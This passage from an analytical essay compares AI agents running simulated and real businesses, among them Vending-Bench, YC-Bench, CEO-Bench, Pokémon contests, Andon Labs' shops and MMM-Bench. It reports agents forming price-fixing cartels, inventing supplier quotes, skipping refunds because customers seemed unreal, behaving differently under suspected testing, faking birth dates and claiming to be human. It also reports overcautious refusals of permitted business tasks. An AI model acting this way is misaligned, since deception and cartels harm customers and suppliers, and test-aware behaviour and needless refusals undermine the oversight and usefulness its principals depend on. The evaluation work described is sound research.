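The September ranking is based on only four games, and GPT-6 Sol won three of them. If three equally good players played four games, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them would win at least three. But GPT-6 Sol also had a large lead in money, and a similar lead over the same models when each played alone, so luck is a less likely explanation. Balances from different rounds aren't comparable, because a model earns less against tougher competitors.

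### Strategic skill without consequences

These models can work out what a rival needs and use that to their advantage. Fable 5, for example, planned to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could control the competitor's prices. AlphaZero did not need this kind of reasoning. But there is little sign that such reasoning decided the results. The models keenest to organise cartels finished last in June and second in July, and September's winner made no price agreements. Good buying and steady management probably mattered more, much as tactics mattered more than conversation for Cicero.

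Refusing to join a cartel also isn't evidence of weak strategy, since price-fixing is a crime in the United States under the Sherman Act. Opus 5 recognised at one point that it might be breaking this law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. The simulation had no courts to punish price-fixing.

All three September models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices. The competitor matched those prices. In a real city, the two wholesalers might talk to each other, and a customer caught inventing quotes could find it harder to get credit.

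The simulated customers also don't have memories like real ones. Their purchases depend on things such as the price, the weather and the day of the week. Over July's six games, Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring their emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5's policy saved about $108 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a company whose customers write reviews could lose more than that by ignoring them.

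The results are harder to interpret because the models know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 justified skipping refunds by saying the customers were not real, so it might treat real ones better. A model that behaves well might be doing so because it suspects a test. Designers can add some of the missing difficulties, such as the deceptive clients in YC-Bench, but they have to decide in advance what those clients can do. With real customers, even making a sale has been hard. The 15 AI-run businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* have made between zero and four sales each, and all have lost money.

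### Players, rules and trust that change

The Arena also fixes who is competing. On a real street, two machines charging $3 for water would attract a third charging $2.50, so a cartel that looked stable with two sellers might last only a month. The founder faces the same problem if a large thermostat manufacturer sees her profits and starts making sensors. She can also choose whom to deal with, by avoiding a difficult hotel chain or selling her company to the manufacturer. An equilibrium calculated for today's players may be useless once one of them leaves.

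People can also change the rules, which no move in chess can do. The founder could join the committee that writes the technical standard for refrigerator sensors, and a rival on the committee might push for a requirement that only its own product meets. Even an ordinary contract is a set of rules that two parties write for themselves, and a clause about late deliveries may matter more than the price. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena could make agreements, but they couldn't make them enforceable or change how the competition worked.

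Trust takes longer to build than any of these simulations last. A supplier that has been paid promptly for four years might let the founder pay 60 days late, which could save the company in a bad winter. As with the safety certificate, the reward is so distant that heavy discounting would favour an agent that routinely pays late, because it would look slightly better than one that pays on time until that winter came.

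AI agents have an additional problem because developers often replace the models, and a new model may behave differently. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game in July, and two months later Opus 5.5 joined none. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie in these tests, but GPT-6 Sol lied, and it is a much cheaper model of the same generation. After an upgrade, a supplier who had learned to trust the founder's agent would have to decide again whether to trust it, or rely on the founder and the contracts she signs.

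## How agents perform in sustained runs

A supplier deciding whether to trust the founder's agent would want to know how similar agents have done when left in charge for a long time. Over a long run, small errors build up while results come late and other people react. Researchers have tested this in video games, in simulated companies and, since 2025, in real shops.

### Finishing a Pokémon game

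In a Pokémon role-playing game, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and uses them to beat a series of rivals called gym leaders. The rules are fixed, many guides are available online, and losing a battle sets the player back only a little. The main difficulty is length, because finishing the game takes thousands of decisions that build on each other.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes early attempts to have language models play Pokémon. In 2025 a Claude model needed 35,000 actions to complete a small part of one game. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, GPT-5 finished a game in 6,470 steps, and Gemini 3 Pro later took 173 hours. A casual human player usually needs about 25 to 30 hours. The runs aren't comparable because they used different games, measures and harnesses, and some harnesses did much of the screen reading.

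Karten and colleagues therefore organised a competition with common rules. Entrants had to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. The game kept running while the agent computed its next action. Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries got that far.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning entry | 40 minutes |
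| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that used a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Without a harness, the models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed and got stuck in conversations. The organisers' harness had a tool for finding the shortest path, separate agents for battles and puzzles, and a central agent that kept the overall plan. The same models did much worse in general harnesses built for programming, such as Claude Code, where they lost track of how far they had got in the story.

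The winning team used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a short program for each one. It then trained a neural network to copy the programs and improved the network's speed through reinforcement learning in a simulator. An agent could write a similar plan for a founder, but she has no simulator of her company where the agent could practice carrying it out.

Speed also explains part of the gap between the entries. The fifth-place team used only 649 actions to the winner's 1,608, but its model took longer to choose each one. That delay would hardly matter in a business where most decisions can wait an hour.

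The failures mostly came from bad records and compounding errors. Some agents stored a false belief about the game and kept acting on it. Others switched back and forth between goals or stuck to a plan that had stopped working. In a separate contest of Pokémon battles, weaker models that made one small mistake often made several more and lost battles they could still have won. In the same contest, specialised systems trained by self-play and on human games beat the language models and came close to the best human players.

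Newer models play more efficiently. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames of game time a model needs to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes at the Game Boy's speed. GPT-5.6 Sol took 79 minutes, Grok 4.6 took over two hours, and Kimi K3 did not reach the badge. Opus 5 took about four times as long as the human record of about 11 minutes, but record holders rehearse a route hundreds of times. In Pokémon Emerald, the average player took four and a half times as long as the best speedrunner. If the ratio is similar in Blue, Opus 5 now plays about as efficiently as an average player.

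### A vending machine for a simulated year

A business simulation removes the problem of reading a screen and adds money, suppliers and customers. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published the first Vending-Bench in 2025, and it became known for the models' breakdowns. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in Vending-Bench fell into loops from which it seldom recovered. Models invented facts and made legal threats. In one run, a Claude model decided that its business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee of $2, and tried to report this to the FBI.

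As in other long chains of steps, one false belief, such as thinking that a delivery had arrived, could spoil every step that followed. The best models could still do better than a beginner on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in the first version, while the one person who tried it finished with $844.

Vending-Bench 2 is the single-player version of Vending-Bench Arena, with the same $500 start and simulated year. A run takes a model 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, change an offer after the agent accepts it, or go out of business. These averages are Andon Labs' results up to late September 2026:

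| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The record has risen by about $820 a month. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, so on this task they have largely overcome the breakdowns of 2025. They differ mainly in the prices they pay for stock. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, did badly because it trusted suppliers too much. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

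The ranking doesn't closely follow general ability. Fable 5.1 earned less than half as much as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, which it replaced, but that difference may be chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 for Opus 5's average. Andon Labs puts the fees for running a model through a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After fees, GPT-6 Sol comes within about $400 of the leader.

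Nobody has published a human score for Vending-Bench 2. When the benchmark launched, Andon Labs estimated that good but not perfect play would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That estimate assumes a player who already knows which products sell and what they should cost. A beginner without that knowledge would earn less and might well lose to the best models.

### Clients who can't be trusted

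In Vending-Bench, sales fall the day after an agent sets a bad price. YC-Bench is designed to give slower and less obvious feedback. The agent runs a start-up for one simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to the work and pays wages that rise with every completed contract.

About a third of the clients are deceptive. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, so the company almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. These clients offer good pay, so the agent can recognise them only by noticing that their contracts keep failing. As trust builds with an honest client, the work its contracts require falls by up to half, so the best strategy is to find one or two honest clients early and stay with them.

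He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Five made a profit on average, and only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 ended with more than $1 million. Deceptive clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. The agent could see only its last 20 turns and whatever it had written in a notebook, and use of the notebook was the best single predictor of success:

| Model | Notes written per 100 turns | Average final funds |
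|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1.27 million |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1.21 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | Over $1 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 |

Taking notes was not enough for an agent to do well. Sonnet 4.6 wrote far more notes than Gemini 3 Flash and earned much less. In one run, Sonnet wrote a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to do one contract at a time, then accepted four contracts on the next turn without checking any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left, then took a contract from a client whose work had never succeeded. Even Opus 4.6 accepted a contract in August from a client on its own blacklist.

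Gemini 3 Flash failed in a simpler way. It repeated the same four commands every turn, rarely inspected contracts and accepted 12 deceptive ones, all of which failed. It survived because its honest contracts earned enough to cover the losses.

A longer memory did not fix this either. When He and colleagues gave four models more of their history, three did best with 30 turns rather than 20. Each of the four had a best length and got worse when the history grew longer than that. The models tended to take fewer useful actions per turn as the history grew.

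There is no human baseline, but a careful person would probably have avoided most of the deceptive clients. There were only six clients to track, one command listed each client's successes and failures, and the instructions warned that some clients were unreliable. The weaker models had this evidence and often drew the right conclusion from it, but they didn't act on it consistently. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger models released since may have closed some of this gap.

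### Running a software company for 500 days

CEO-Bench gives the agent a much larger company to run. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and manages prices, advertising, product development, computing capacity and negotiations with large buyers. It works by writing programs that call 34 tools and search a database of 19 tables. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and customers' tastes drift.

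Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| The other 12 models | Under $0.1 million | 0 to 3 of 3 |

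A program without a language model won. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought computing capacity based on recent use. The comparison favored the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one, while each model had to learn the market during its only run. Like AlphaZero, the program had the advantage of practice runs that could be discarded.

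The better models behaved more like good managers. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Competitors found these improvements harder to copy. Fable 5 also kept revising its plan until the end. Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting, and finished with about $71,000.

The changing market was one of the main difficulties. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better. Even in a 50-day version, no model finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal, but 50 days may also be too short for spending on growth to pay off.

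The test measures only cash on day 500, so two agents counted as successes despite losing all their customers. GPT-5.6 Sol quickly built a large customer base but let it shrink to nothing by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. An owner left with $11 million and no customers would no longer have a working company. Measuring the value of the business as well would probably change the ranking.

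Chen and colleagues estimate very loosely that a perfect player could reach $2.2 billion, and Fable 5's best run reached less than 1% of that. They give no human result. An experienced founder would probably avoid the early bankruptcies but would struggle to search 19 tables every week, so it is hard to guess whether she would finish ahead.

### Project Vend, a shop and a café

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a real vending operation in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent lost money at first, sold engraved tungsten cubes, let employees talk it into steep discounts and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

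Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same problems across the company's real deployments. The agents used their tools well and could handle small tasks, but were bad at long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

In a second attempt in December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* gave one AI agent $1,000 to run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise it. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was ruined. A supervising agent adds little protection if it shares the weaknesses of the agent it supervises, much as repeated votes from one model confirm its mistakes.

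Both failures had more to do with handling people than with arithmetic. Claudius could calculate a margin, but it gave in when customers pressured it. A human shopkeeper would have found it much easier to refuse a colleague who wanted a free games console.

The office machine has since improved a lot. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think "humans can do much better." He is describing his own company's work, and an office is an easy market because the customers are in the building every day and a competitor can't open next door. Still, his view in June 2026 is much more positive than his company's report ten months earlier, and it fits the steady rise in Vending-Bench 2 scores.

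Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in spring 2026, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000, a credit card and authority over two human employees. The rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months if the shop sold nothing. A human manager might also lose money there, and Backlund and Petersson say they opened the shop to find out where agents fail, not to earn a retail profit. A profit or loss would therefore be weak evidence of Luna's ability.

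Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* lists a press report that the agent lied, kept its workers under surveillance and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Almost no human manager of a San Francisco shop would make the last mistake, because they would know that shop assistants have to work on site.

Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. It arranged permits, hired staff, designed the menu and found suppliers, but the press reported mixed-up orders. Language models are well suited to permits and menus because the rules are public and thousands of examples exist. The problems in these deployments have come more from information that nobody wrote down, such as what is already in the storeroom and whether the person making a request is telling the truth. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning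 and vulnerability to manipulation among the difficulties exposed by real deployments.

### Fifteen new businesses in 77 hours

People chose the businesses that Claudius, Luna and Mona ran, but in Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) the agent also has to decide what to sell. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a card, web hosting and email. The models could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

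| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The 15 businesses lost $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away a Santa actor who was available within the 24-hour limit. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that the model's decision to do so little came more from pessimism than from data. A business that never opened would have lost nothing, so the ranking measures caution more than skill.

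Claude Fable 5.2 found things that people would pay for, but finding customers cost more than the sales brought in. Its best sellers were energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. Andon Labs lists four sales and a loss of $134 for the energy-code business. That business had revenue of $316, so it must have spent about $450, or $112 for each $79 sale. The funeral business spent roughly $840 to win two orders worth a total of $338.

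All eleven sales came through Google ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. Eleven sales at 1.7% means there were about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at 4%. At the same average price, revenue would have been about $1,640, against total spending of $1,710. So if Fable 5.2's pages had been as persuasive as ordinary human ones, its five businesses together would have almost broken even, not counting the cost of filling the extra orders.

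That judgement is probably too harsh. The 4% presumably comes mostly from established businesses that have reviews and have been adjusting their pages for months, while Fable 5.2's businesses were at most three days old. People who start a company with $1,000 also rarely make a profit by the end of the first week. The agents' failure suggests that they had too little experience with real customers and weak judgement about what to sell, but 77 hours was too short to find out whether they would have learned.

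The three models also differed in how they handled obstacles. Gemini 4 Neon completed several tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

### Why the simulated results look better

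GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the vending simulation, while its successor couldn't sell anything to real people. Some of that difference is due to time, since a model three days into Vending-Bench 2 has probably bought its first stock and is also losing money. But the simulation also supplies customers, which are what real businesses find hardest to get.

In Vending-Bench 2, customers are there from the start. CEO-Bench makes the agent look for them, but in a market that follows a formula. Slightly simplified, the expected number of new prospects in a group of customers is

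$$E[n] = R \cdot D \cdot F \cdot \Big(N + \sum_c L_c\, x_c\Big)$$

where *x<sub>c</sub>* is the spending on advertising channel *c*, *L<sub>c</sub>* is how well that channel works, *N* is the number who come through other customers, *R* is reputation, *D* allows for how much of the market is already taken, and *F* covers the season, the economy and social media. An agent doesn't know these numbers, but it can estimate them from its records, because they exist and change only gradually. If it spends twice as much on a channel under the same conditions, it can expect twice as many prospects from that channel.

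The formula doesn't account for a product that nobody wants. CEO-Bench represents a product only by its quality, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't found a reliable way to test whether a model can propose a different kind of product. MMM-Bench mainly tests this ability. For a business idea with no demand, *L<sub>c</sub>* is close to zero in every channel, and analyzing the records more carefully can't raise it.

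Simulated people are also easier to deal with than real ones. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers, which lets agents gain from promises that no real supplier would believe. Claude Opus 5.5's invented quotes also worked on these suppliers. Real customers at Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, talked the agent into losses.

Models that recognise that they are being tested could score too high or too low. Skipping refunds, as Claude Fable 5 did in the Arena, raises the score, but a model that suspects a test might trade more cautiously and earn less.

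Results from real deployments are also biased, because people often step in. Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened in the 2025 deployments, and human employees serve the customers at its shop. Some of the agents would presumably have done worse without that help. MMM-Bench allowed no human help, which is one reason its results look so much poorer than Petersson's account of the office machine.

All these comparisons also rest on very few runs. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs on CEO-Bench ended with $11.3 million and the other two ended in bankruptcy, so its best run is a poor guide to what a founder could expect from it. If a model goes bankrupt once in three independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its risk of bankruptcy stretches from 1% to 91%. CEO-Bench used the same random seed for every run, so it tested each model in only one version of the market.

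There is still no direct comparison of agents and people running businesses, and one would be expensive. If 10% of people who started a business with $1,000 were making a profit after three months, and 5% of agents were, detecting that difference would take about 440 businesses of each kind and some $880,000 in starting capital. Developers would probably have replaced the models by the end of the three-month test.
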